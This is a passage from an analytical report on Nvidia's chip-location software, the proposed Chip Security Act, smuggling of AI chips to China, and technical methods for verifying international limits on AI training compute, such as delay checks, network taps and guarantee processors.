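About three months after the first reports of Nvidia's software, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and questioned whether its requirements were feasible. But Foster told MIT Technology Review, according to Infobae's summary, that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they had "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment and has not confirmed his account. Foster also said he hadn't asked why, if tracking was feasible, the company didn't introduce it voluntarily.

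Foster sponsors the bill and is the only named source for this conversation, so his account needs some caution. But Nvidia's product supports him on the narrow question of whether the company can estimate a chip's location. The association's objection may still be sincere. It speaks for many companies, and checking every exported chip by a legal deadline is much harder than demonstrating software to willing customers.

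In early October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking. The company avoided the question and sent a statement that authorities and journalists had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, tiny compared with the computing power China already had. In 2025 Huang had said there was no diversion. About two months after the statement, he told senators that smuggling was happening.

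### AMD, Intel, Google and the bill's corporate supporters

The positions of Nvidia's competitors are less clear. Legis1, a service that follows legislation, lists AMD, Intel, Google, TSMC, Dell and the US Chamber of Commerce among the organisations engaged on the bill, along with Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and counts 31 registered lobbying firms. Legis1 concludes from this breadth that the bill hasn't provoked corporate opposition that could split its supporters. But lobbying only shows that a company cares about a bill, and at least part of the industry was against this one, since the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to it.

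Legis1 doesn't report whether AMD or Intel supports the bill. Both belong to the association, but Foster's account of Nvidia suggests that the group's objection may not reflect every member's view. If the bill passed, AMD could build on its chips' security modules and Intel on its verification service. The bill covers chips by export category, so AMD would face the same requirements as Nvidia for comparable products.

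Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of the AI chips in its data centres, including those it designs itself, for security reasons. This shows that a large operator finds the information worth having, but because Google was tracking chips in its own buildings, it doesn't show that a seller can get the same information from an unwilling buyer.

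A group of companies wrote a letter supporting the Act in June 2026. Companies that sell security or location technology, such as GeoComply, have a commercial interest in the bill because it would bring them customers. However, GeoComply's argument for delay checks is based on physics and doesn't depend on trusting the company.

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the day before House members questioned Huang in private, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as Megaspeed. BIS could use the tool's records of which chips a company has, and where, in its audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the plan as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter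 controls.

Nvidia also said the same day that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery and apply BIS's new remote-access rules worldwide. It backed legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis, and said a new chief compliance officer would report to both Huang and the board.

The requirement to use Fleet Intelligence doesn't cover many buyers, such as an American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia or a foreign company that buys servers for its own use. A smuggler's shell company could avoid the requirement by not calling itself a cloud company. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a customer that refuses. Nvidia could stop selling to that customer, as it did with Megaspeed, but this would matter little to a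 smuggler who already had the chips.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. If five million were in use, 100,000 would be 2% of them. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 that is more than four times the number Fleet Intelligence covers.

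The customers who enrolled those 100,000 GPUs also did so while the tool was optional. One early user was Lambda, an American cloud company that has used it on its research team's Blackwell and Hopper chips. The new requirement should bring in more of the companies that US officials worry about, so the number of GPUs enrolled in Southeast Asia would be a better sign of progress than the worldwide total.

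### What Huang told the Senate about tracking

According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after the White House intervened.

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent chip smuggling, Mollman reported. Nvidia had introduced the same software a year earlier without mentioning smuggling. Huang also cited the new requirement for customers, but said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it was too complex, and that industry and government would have to work together.

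Huang blamed the chain of resale, and so kept a narrower version of the claim that Nvidia couldn't track its products after sale. Nvidia can now estimate a chip's location if its owner runs the agent, but it still can't follow a server from one reseller to the next. As an example, Huang said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to check shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Fleet Intelligence wouldn't have helped with servers that were still in their boxes.

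Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of misleading the public by saying that Nvidia had found no diversion. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His answer addressed only one customer, but his 2025 statements were about Nvidia's chips in general.

In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Location software can't detect remote use, so Nvidia's promise to apply the remote-access rules is more relevant to his complaint.

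It is also unclear who at Nvidia would have acted on a warning from the software. Lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them the day before the Senate hearing that he was not in charge of it. The new chief compliance officer is supposed to take on that responsibility. Nvidia was still considering outside candidates when it announced the post.

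## What would an agreement between states need to know beyond a chip's location?

Knowing where chips are is enough to enforce a rule that only bars them from China, but an agreement between states would probably limit what people do with chips, wherever they are. Even if every AI chip in the world ran software like Fleet Intelligence and reported its true location, an inspector couldn't tell from the locations which chips were training a dangerous new model and which were answering customers' questions. How much more the inspector would need to know depends on the rule. A simple one would be that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations without declaring it first.

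### What the rule would catch

The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. But the EU relies on companies to report their own figures and has no independent technical way to check them (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Assume that a real training run achieves 40% of that. One chip then does about 3.45 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs

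10²⁵ ÷ (3.45 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

Ten thousand H100s could finish it in 29 days, and 1,000 could in about 290. About 750 H100s, the number at which BIS's new remote-access limit applies, would need nearly 13 months.

Proposed agreements set very different limits on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit runs above a specific number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Ten thousand H100s would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years. The number of chips that inspectors can safely overlook therefore varies a thousandfold.

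To enforce any of these limits, inspectors must establish:

1. how many AI chips exist;
2. where they are;
3. which of them are connected well enough to train one model together;
4. what they are running;
5. whether anyone has undeclared chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem slightly differently. They would check that declared training runs are genuine and follow the rules, that nobody uses known data centres for undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so strengthening the others gains little.

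### Counting and locating the chips

Nobody has a complete record of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts 20.2 million and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, 1% of them in one network could finish the 10²⁵ run in a month.

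Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking for large sites and used public sources.

New chips are much easier to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples from manufacture to destruction instead.

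For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart describe a method that needs no new technology: each state declares its data centres, and inspectors check them with visits and cameras. Delay checks, the high-tech alternative, would require less access to buildings. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips, including the H100, could protect their secret keys from the most capable governments, because the chips don't appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing.

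That is a tougher standard than export enforcement usually needs. Most smuggling cases so far have involved brokers and shell companies, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. A delay check that exposes a reseller in Malaysia may be useless against an intelligence agency that can extract keys in a laboratory.

States may also worry that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the risk but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

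### Chips that train together

The location of two chips doesn't show whether they are working together. A developer can split a training run between data centres, and better methods would let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each take part in a run that would once have needed one very large site. Baker and colleagues therefore count chips under one organisation's control as a single cluster, wherever they are.

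Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of it consistent, so the slow links would make training across pods impractical. The links could still carry text, which would let the owner run a trained chatbot on a pod.

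By the calculation above, 128 H100s working alone would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. They could reach 10²⁴ in less than eight months, so a stricter agreement would need smaller pods. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment, and monitor them with cameras, without seeing the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if states need an agreement soon. But it could prevent legitimate work with images and video, which requires more data, and developers might find ways to train over slower links.

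### What the chips are running

If chips are connected well enough to train a large model, inspectors need evidence of what those chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle reveal a violation on its own, and a state could use several in case one fails.

The first layer uses security features in the chips. One feature, secure boot, lets a chip run only approved system software, which could make the chip sign a record of the code and data that produced each model. An inspector would compare these records with the owner's declarations. The records would have to cover everything the chip did, because a partial record could leave out a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues think today's chips are probably not secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD products that protect data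 during processing and prove a chip's identity.

The second layer is network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could then compare this sample with the traffic the declared work should produce. Taps can be attached to existing equipment, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware for taps to cover all the traffic between chips. Taps don't help if the traffic is encrypted and the owner doesn't share the key.

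In the third layer, sensors measure quantities such as electrical power, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work. The owner saves intermediate results during a training run. An inspector picks a segment at random, runs it again on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the result is about the same. A match shows that the declared run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. The sensors help detect hidden work, which should make the declared run look too slow or the chips use too much power.

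This form of accounting always leaves a margin of error, which matters more at larger sites. If inspectors can account for 95% of the work at a data centre with 200,000 H100s, the other 5% is equivalent to 10,000 chips, which could finish an undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same margin would be equivalent to 500 chips, which would need about 19 months. Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors and taps are best suited to agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a major concern.

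The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology and can reveal any kind of cheating, including tampering with the equipment used for the other layers. Their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, but a government could choose a much smaller group for a secret project and watch them closely. AI could also reduce the number of staff needed.

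Simpler ways to judge what a chip is doing are easier to cheat. According to Ansari, software that analyzes power use, network traffic and similar measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when users were not trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested it on users who were. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could make training look like ordinary use by accepting a 20% loss of speed.

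Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Ansari considers them a weak defence against cheating because they were designed to find faults and are accessible through the firmware. Even a perfect counter would not be enough to enforce the rule, because a chatbot with enough customers could legally use 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would have to link the operations to a particular training run.

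### A second processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), describes a design that could make this link. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small additional computer, the guarantee processor, and all data and instructions to and from the chip would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently.

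The guarantee processors on thousands of chips could exchange signed messages and add up the operations that went into a model. They could then certify that the total was below 10²⁵ without revealing the exact number, the model or the data. This is the most direct measurement anyone has proposed for the hypothetical rule. The processors could also check a chip's approximate location, test a model's abilities or, if the parties agreed, block a forbidden run. Blocking runs would make the processor a kind of kill switch, and Nvidia has opposed kill switches.

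The design would need an enclosure that could resist tampering by governments and a supply chain that all sides trusted. Ansari adds that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much it would slow down the AI chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also consider the non-technical conditions that would have to be met before states trusted such devices.

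Ansari rated 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The methods a treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip and proving cryptographically how someone trained a model, were among the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are at the other end of the scale and already available, but they cover only each company's own customers.

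### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these measurements apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A hidden data centre has no sensors, so finding it is a separate problem, which gets harder as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of three sizes.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that satellites can see. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. In one test on satellite images, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

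Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable unless they are deliberately concealed, and that inspectors couldn't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training computation. A site with 1,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations in less than ten months, but would need about 80 years to exceed 10²⁷. Even 10,000 H100s would need eight years to exceed the higher limit. Satellites could therefore provide much of the verification under the loosest proposals and very little under the strictest. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a limit that is easy to enforce today may soon allow the models it was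 meant to prevent.

Hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If inspectors then tracked every new chip, nobody could add to the hidden stock. Good records from before the agreement would therefore help. Avellar and Grunewald write that smuggling makes a future agreement harder to verify because diverted chips are hard to trace or recover. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, but two have no method for finding hidden sites.

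### What a location system would supply

An agreement could use several parts of a location system built for export controls. The table shows which of the five questions each part would help answer.

| Part | How many chips? | Where are they? | Which train together? | What are they running? | Are any undeclared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Partly: prevents an owner from counting one chip twice | Only with landmarks | No | No | Partly: the maker's list of keys can show that chips are missing |
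| Attestation | No | Only with landmarks | No | Partly: identifies the firmware, but not the training run | No |
| Landmark servers | No | Yes, roughly, if the chip is on and connected | No | No | No |
| Registry | Partly: includes only registered chips | Partly: records what the owner has claimed | No | No | Partly: can show that a registered chip is missing, but not where it is |
| Tamper reports | No | Partly: warn that a reply may be false | No | Partly: warn that the firmware check may be false | No |

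The parts would be most useful for counting and locating chips. None of them would show which chips are working together, and attestation only partly shows what the chips are running. It can confirm that a chip in Johor has Nvidia's approved firmware, but the same firmware can support a legal chatbot or an illegal training run. Baker and colleagues' signed records of code and data would extend attestation to the computation itself, which is the most natural way to build on a location system.

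Tamper reports affect how far inspectors can trust the other information they receive. Ansari argues that an agreement only needs chips that show when someone has tampered with them, not tamper-proof chips, which is closer to how the International Atomic Energy Agency works. But Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would then have to examine random samples of chips in person to check for tampering.

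### Chips that export controls don't reach

The proposed law doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so the system would give China no information about a data centre in Texas. The same firmware would work on chips there, and landmarks could be put near them, but this would add little because anyone can already locate the biggest data centres from public records and satellite images. China would mainly want to know what those data centres were running, and American companies and the US government have the most reason to keep that secret.

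The export system would also miss chips that Chinese companies design and sell in China, such as the 572,000 that Huawei reportedly shipped in the first half of 2026. If one operator had a tenth of those chips, and each did a quarter of the work of an H100, they could together finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. China could therefore use its own chips to break the rule if an agreement covered only American ones.

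Huawei's chips may have some of the necessary features. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced confidential computing, which relies on secure boot. But BIS can't make Huawei install firmware for location checks, and inspectors would need access to its production records to know how many chips it had made. Koopmanschap and Barten propose stopping production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They don't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing such a rule at home.

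Older chips are a problem in every country, because a firmware update cannot add a protected circuit to a chip that lacks one. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could add equipment instead. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofitting chips as well as building the features into new ones. Scher and Thiergart favour an enclosure fitted around an existing chip, because both sides could check the enclosure's small processor more easily than a whole new AI chip. Sensors could also go on existing machines, but precise measurements might require one for every chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Adding any of this equipment would first require finding the chips.

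Koopmanschap and Barten propose that, as a last resort, owners switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Inspectors couldn't use a delay check to tell a switched-off chip from a smuggled one, so they would need cameras or regular visits to confirm that the chip was still there and still off.

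## Will export controls mature the hardware faster than research aimed at treaties?

Export controls have brought location checks into use faster than treaty research has produced anything in use, but they have done much less for tamper-resistant hardware or for checks on what chips are doing. Software that can report where AI chips are runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, while equipment that could check chips' workloads for an agreement between states exists only in a few pilot projects. It is unclear how much export controls contributed to the software, since data centres had their own reasons to want most of it.

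### Where the two tracks stand

A verification method matures in stages. Someone publishes a design, and someone builds a prototype that works on real chips. Ordinary owners then use it in their data centres (field use). Adversaries, or people paid to act like them, try to defeat it. Finally, a law requires it. The order can vary, and a method can be in wide use before anyone has seriously attacked it.

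The table shows how far each track had got by 4 December 2026.

| Stage | Location checks for export controls | Workload checks and tamper-resistant hardware for treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Design | April 2024: Brass and Aarne's proposal | 2020: early call for verifiable AI development; 2023–2025: detailed designs |
| Prototype | By 2025: basic delay check on an H100; December 2025: reports of Nvidia's software | 2026: pilots on racks of H100s and H200s |
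| Field use | May 2026: general release of Fleet Intelligence; 30 November 2026: Nvidia announces that neoclouds outside the US must use it | None |
| Testing by adversaries | No published test of a delay check | 2026: red team at work on one testbed |
| Legal requirement | None; Chip Security Act not yet law | None |

The export track took about two years to get from Brass and Aarne's proposal to the general release of Nvidia's software, which TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates to May. But Nvidia has not shown that the GPU signs the messages used for timing, so the software may fall short of what Brass and Aarne designed. The 30 November requirement also comes from a company, not a law, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date for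 it.

Treaty research started earlier. Amodo, a British engineering firm, traces the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks. Six years later, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with a system that repeats declared work to check the result. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers for a government-funded red team, which tries to break the system. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Both descriptions come from the companies, which would benefit if the field grew.

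Methods developed for export controls are therefore already in use in the field, though nobody has published an attack on them. Researchers working on treaty verification have begun inviting attacks on their methods, which are not yet in use.

### How long treaty researchers expected to need

Scher and Thiergart published development times for dozens of methods in November 2024. The table's last column adds those times to the publication date, as if work had started immediately.

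| Method | Estimated time | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Late 2025 |
| Slow links between small pods of chips | Under 1 year | Late 2025 |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | Late 2025 to late 2029 |
| Re-running parts of declared work | 1–5 years | Late 2025 to late 2029 |
| Guarantee processor fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years, plus about a year to produce and install | Late 2026 to late 2027 |
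| Delay checks | 2–4 years | Late 2026 to late 2028 |
| Guarantee processors in general | 2–5 years | Late 2026 to late 2029 |

Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence 18 months after this estimate, before the earliest date for delay checks. This is weaker evidence than it looks that export demand speeds up development, because Nvidia used the keys its chips already had, while Scher and Thiergart wanted keys that could withstand the most capable governments. They thought that if states needed new chips for that, development alone would take at least two years.

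Of the two quickest methods, a registry needed less than a year of work, yet in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing that BIS create one. For the other, inspectors could slow the links between pods with existing networking equipment, but no data centre has a reason to accept that until an agreement requires it. The main obstacle to methods like these is that nobody with the authority to require them has done so, rather than any limit in the technology.

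Other estimates are vaguer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separated hardware methods that governments could introduce quickly from those that might need several years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still concluded that, given serious effort, states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

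Nobody has made that effort so far. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that technical verification for international agreements had fewer than a dozen projects worldwide, with about 15 full-time engineers and less than £15 million in total spending. Milton runs Amodo and admits to "talking our own book", so he has a reason to make the field look neglected. But even if he missed half of the engineers, there would be only 30. A network of landmarks for delay checks would cost about $25 million over two years at the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, probably more than treaty researchers have spent in total.

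The difference in how fast the two tracks have moved therefore partly reflects their budgets, and it doesn't show that treaty research would be slow if a government funded it properly. Such funding may be coming, because on 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to review existing pilots and to host experiments with companies and other governments in 2027. He also suggests that the institute try to disguise training as ordinary use, which nothing in export enforcement would test.

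### Why export enforcement could be faster

Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcing export controls offers a chance to test methods that could later support an agreement, and that these methods would be useful in the meantime. That is a big practical advantage over methods that are useful only once a treaty exists.

One advantage of export controls is that Nvidia already pays for location checks. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Fleet Intelligence is free to customers. Nvidia covers the cost because the US government decides where it may sell its chips, and a few million dollars a year is little compared with those sales. A company that builds treaty equipment has no such sales to fund its work. Milton thinks verification equipment could end up in every AI data centre in the world, but an investor would be taking a risk on that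 happening.

A law would also set a deadline, which is one year for the Chip Security Act's first rule. Treaty researchers can set their own deadlines but face no consequences for missing them.

Rare failures are hard to study without a large number of chips. If 0.1% of honest chips failed each round of checks, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 100 failures, enough for engineers to start sorting them by cause. A pilot with 64 GPUs would produce one failure every 16 rounds on average. Those 64 would probably also share a network connection, so engineers would learn almost nothing about how often chips in Johor or Jakarta would fail. Nvidia could already be collecting this information, but it hasn't published any failure rates.

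Export controls also give chipmakers a reason to cooperate, and treaty researchers need that cooperation. An outside engineer can buy a server and attach a power meter to it, but only Nvidia can change the firmware on Nvidia's chips. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware that would need redesigning for complete network taps is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip. They also see a commercial argument for workload checks. If the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might replace some countrywide bans with narrower rules, and chipmakers could sell more. Congress has not offered chipmakers that bargain, since the Chip Security Act calls only for recommendations on looser controls.

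Smugglers also test enforcement. A red team can think of replica servers, but the Super Micro conspirators allegedly staged an inspection, which suggests how far people will go when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake. Avellar and Grunewald drew on that case to work out how inspectors should guard against impostors and replicas.

So far, though, smugglers have had to get past inspections and paperwork, not delay checks. A smuggler whose shell company is about to disappear has no reason to fake a chip's location, because it's much easier to leave the software off. Only an owner who wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to fake it. The requirement for neoclouds could bring in such owners for the first time. That makes it a more interesting test than the 100,000 GPUs whose owners enrolled voluntarily, although the adversary would still be a cloud company rather than an intelligence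 agency.

Export enforcement might also help with tracking new chips, a problem that treaty researchers have somewhat neglected. Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the policies in eight proposed agreements by whether they control what monitored chips do, track new chips or find hidden ones. They found that the proposals focused on the first group more than the other two. An export agency cares most about where chips go after the sale, so its experience with tracking would be useful.

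### Why it could go in the wrong direction

Avellar and Grunewald considered only methods that the government could introduce within about a year, using existing technology and legal powers. That was sensible for a paper about enforcement, but it excluded everything that needs long development, such as tamper-proof enclosures or proofs of how someone trained a model. Export enforcement can therefore test the methods on their list, but these need the least maturing. They also concede that most of these methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner, who supplies the documents or video that the auditor examines.

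The law might not make chipmakers develop anything new either. Commerce could accept audits or company certificates and never require stronger hardware. If it did require stronger hardware but took the four years that Rehman counted, a law signed at the end of 2026 would not have that effect until the end of 2030. By Scher and Thiergart's slowest estimate, guarantee processors would have been ready in late 2029 if work had started when they published. So even a well-enforced Act could require better hardware later than an adequately funded research programme would have delivered it.

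A company will usually build only what a rule requires. Voltgrid News cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to show that a chip in Kuala Lumpur isn't in China, so neither Nvidia nor its customers have much reason to pay for anything better. Chipmakers have even less reason to add tamper resistance, because they would have to spend money and perhaps chip area on protection against governments, when their regulator is mostly worried about resellers. Baker and colleagues warn that chipmakers may put performance ahead of security, and an export rule that tolerates moderately secure keys wouldn't change that.

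Companies may also keep secret what they learn from field use. Nvidia has published the source code of the agent that customers install, but no results of attacks on its location service. One argument for secrecy, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges, is that published research on verification could help people evade it. But a rival state is unlikely to trust a system just because its maker's private tests found it secure. Openness may also produce better testing. One expert told Baker and colleagues that a hardware security laboratory does about 90% of its red teaming on open-source designs, because they are much easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix them.

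The most basic objection is that better location checks do not advance the other technologies that treaties may need. Ansari names four that deserve investment because together they could make agreements verifiable: counting operations on the chip, proving how someone trained a model, guarantee processors, and operating licences built into the hardware. Nvidia's location software advances none of them. The House version of the Chip Security Act has also moved away from operating licences, which Foster wanted for export controls. Ansari also says attestation needs more research before governments can rely on it, although Nvidia uses a version of it every day.

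Export rules do create some demand for information about how people use chips. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 limits how much computing power a data centre can offer to companies from China and certain other countries. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits of cloud providers go further, because the providers would have to calculate how many operations each customer had used:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

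Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. A provider that can't measure it could estimate it from power use or assume a standard figure. By this formula, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days uses about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation and 4.7 × 10²⁴ at 60%, so a provider that assumed 40% when the true figure was 60% would miss a third of the total. Even an accurate total wouldn't show what the customer was doing, but an agreement would need the same accounting as a starting point, and cloud companies would already have learned how to do it.

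### What made Nvidia act?

These arguments all assume that export controls caused the progress on the export track. The evidence for this differs for each part of Nvidia's system.

Export enforcement almost certainly wasn't why Nvidia put the secret keys in its chips. Nvidia shipped an estimated half a million H100s in 2023, before Brass and Aarne proposed using the keys for location checks. Chips have such features mainly because they improve cybersecurity, according to Baker and colleagues. Cloud customers want their data protected during processing. The keys are the hardest part of the system to add later, and Nvidia had already built them for paying customers.

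Nvidia also had a commercial reason to build the monitoring software, which it first presented as a maintenance tool. The company would probably have released something similar even if nobody had ever smuggled a chip.

Export pressure better explains the location estimate, because a data centre operator normally knows what country its servers are in. News of the software came in December 2025, seven months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. The timing alone is weak evidence, though, and Google was already tracking its own chips for security reasons. If Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia is accurate, the company knew it could estimate its chips' locations and needed a reason to, so the bill sped up the capability's release more than its development.

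The requirement of 30 November is the clearest case of outside pressure, but several kinds of pressure came at once. Fleet Intelligence had been available to everyone for six months and the Chip Security Act had existed for 18 months, but Nvidia had not made the tool compulsory for anyone. Then, within three weeks, Huang resigned and returned, BIS introduced its remote-access rule and put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Congress scheduled hearings. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Huang's first appearance, and TecnoAndroid considered the timing no coincidence.

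The scandal can't be separated from the threat of legislation, because it strengthened that threat. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* reported on 3 December that the affair had given new life to the bills on chip exports. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His figure may be optimistic because he favours stricter rules, and it isn't specific to the Chip Security Act. The Act was already gaining support before Huang resigned, since senators had included it in their defence bill by 11 November.

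Nvidia's announcement made an existing tool compulsory for some customers and gave it a new official purpose, but included no new technology. Export pressure seems to have influenced what Nvidia admits, releases and requires more than what its chips can do. This matters for an international agreement because requiring the use of existing features could make them common quickly, while a tamper-proof enclosure would still take years to design, however much pressure a company was under.

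Researchers who think about treaties also supplied some of the ideas that export enforcement is now putting into practice. Brass and Aarne proposed location checks while at a think tank concerned with AI policy generally, and Aarne later helped design the guarantee processor for use in agreements. If the export track looks faster, that is partly because it started with a design others had already worked out.

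### Which parts have moved

Demand from export controls has probably advanced four things: estimating a chip's location from delays, checking its identity routinely in the field, keeping inventories that an auditor can examine, and inspecting data centres without being fooled by replicas. Inspection may prove the most valuable. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors with good physical access can often make up for immature technology, so an agreement reached soon would depend heavily on people who know how to inspect a data centre. American inspectors are getting that experience in Southeast Asia, and no treaty project offers it on the same scale.

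Export demand has done little or nothing to advance taps, power sensors, re-running declared work, slow links between pods or tamper-proof enclosures. Nor has it produced public evidence on whether a well-equipped laboratory could extract a key from a Blackwell chip. Progress on all of these still depends mainly on the small group that Milton counted. Baker and colleagues write that investment, pilots and red teaming will determine whether states one day find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies". Export enforcement is adding to the tried-and-tested technologies, but only those for checking location and identity.

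Some events in 2027 could change this assessment. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, Commerce will have to send Congress its recommendations within 210 days. A recommendation that GPUs sign every timed message, or that new chips show signs of tampering, would mean that export law was starting to improve the hardware, while a recommendation of periodic audits would mean it was not. Nvidia could also let outsiders attack its location service and publish the results, which would put the export track ahead on testing as well as on field use. If the hearings fade from the news and Nvidia still hasn't set a start date for its neoclouds, the scandal probably mattered more than any lasting demand for verification.

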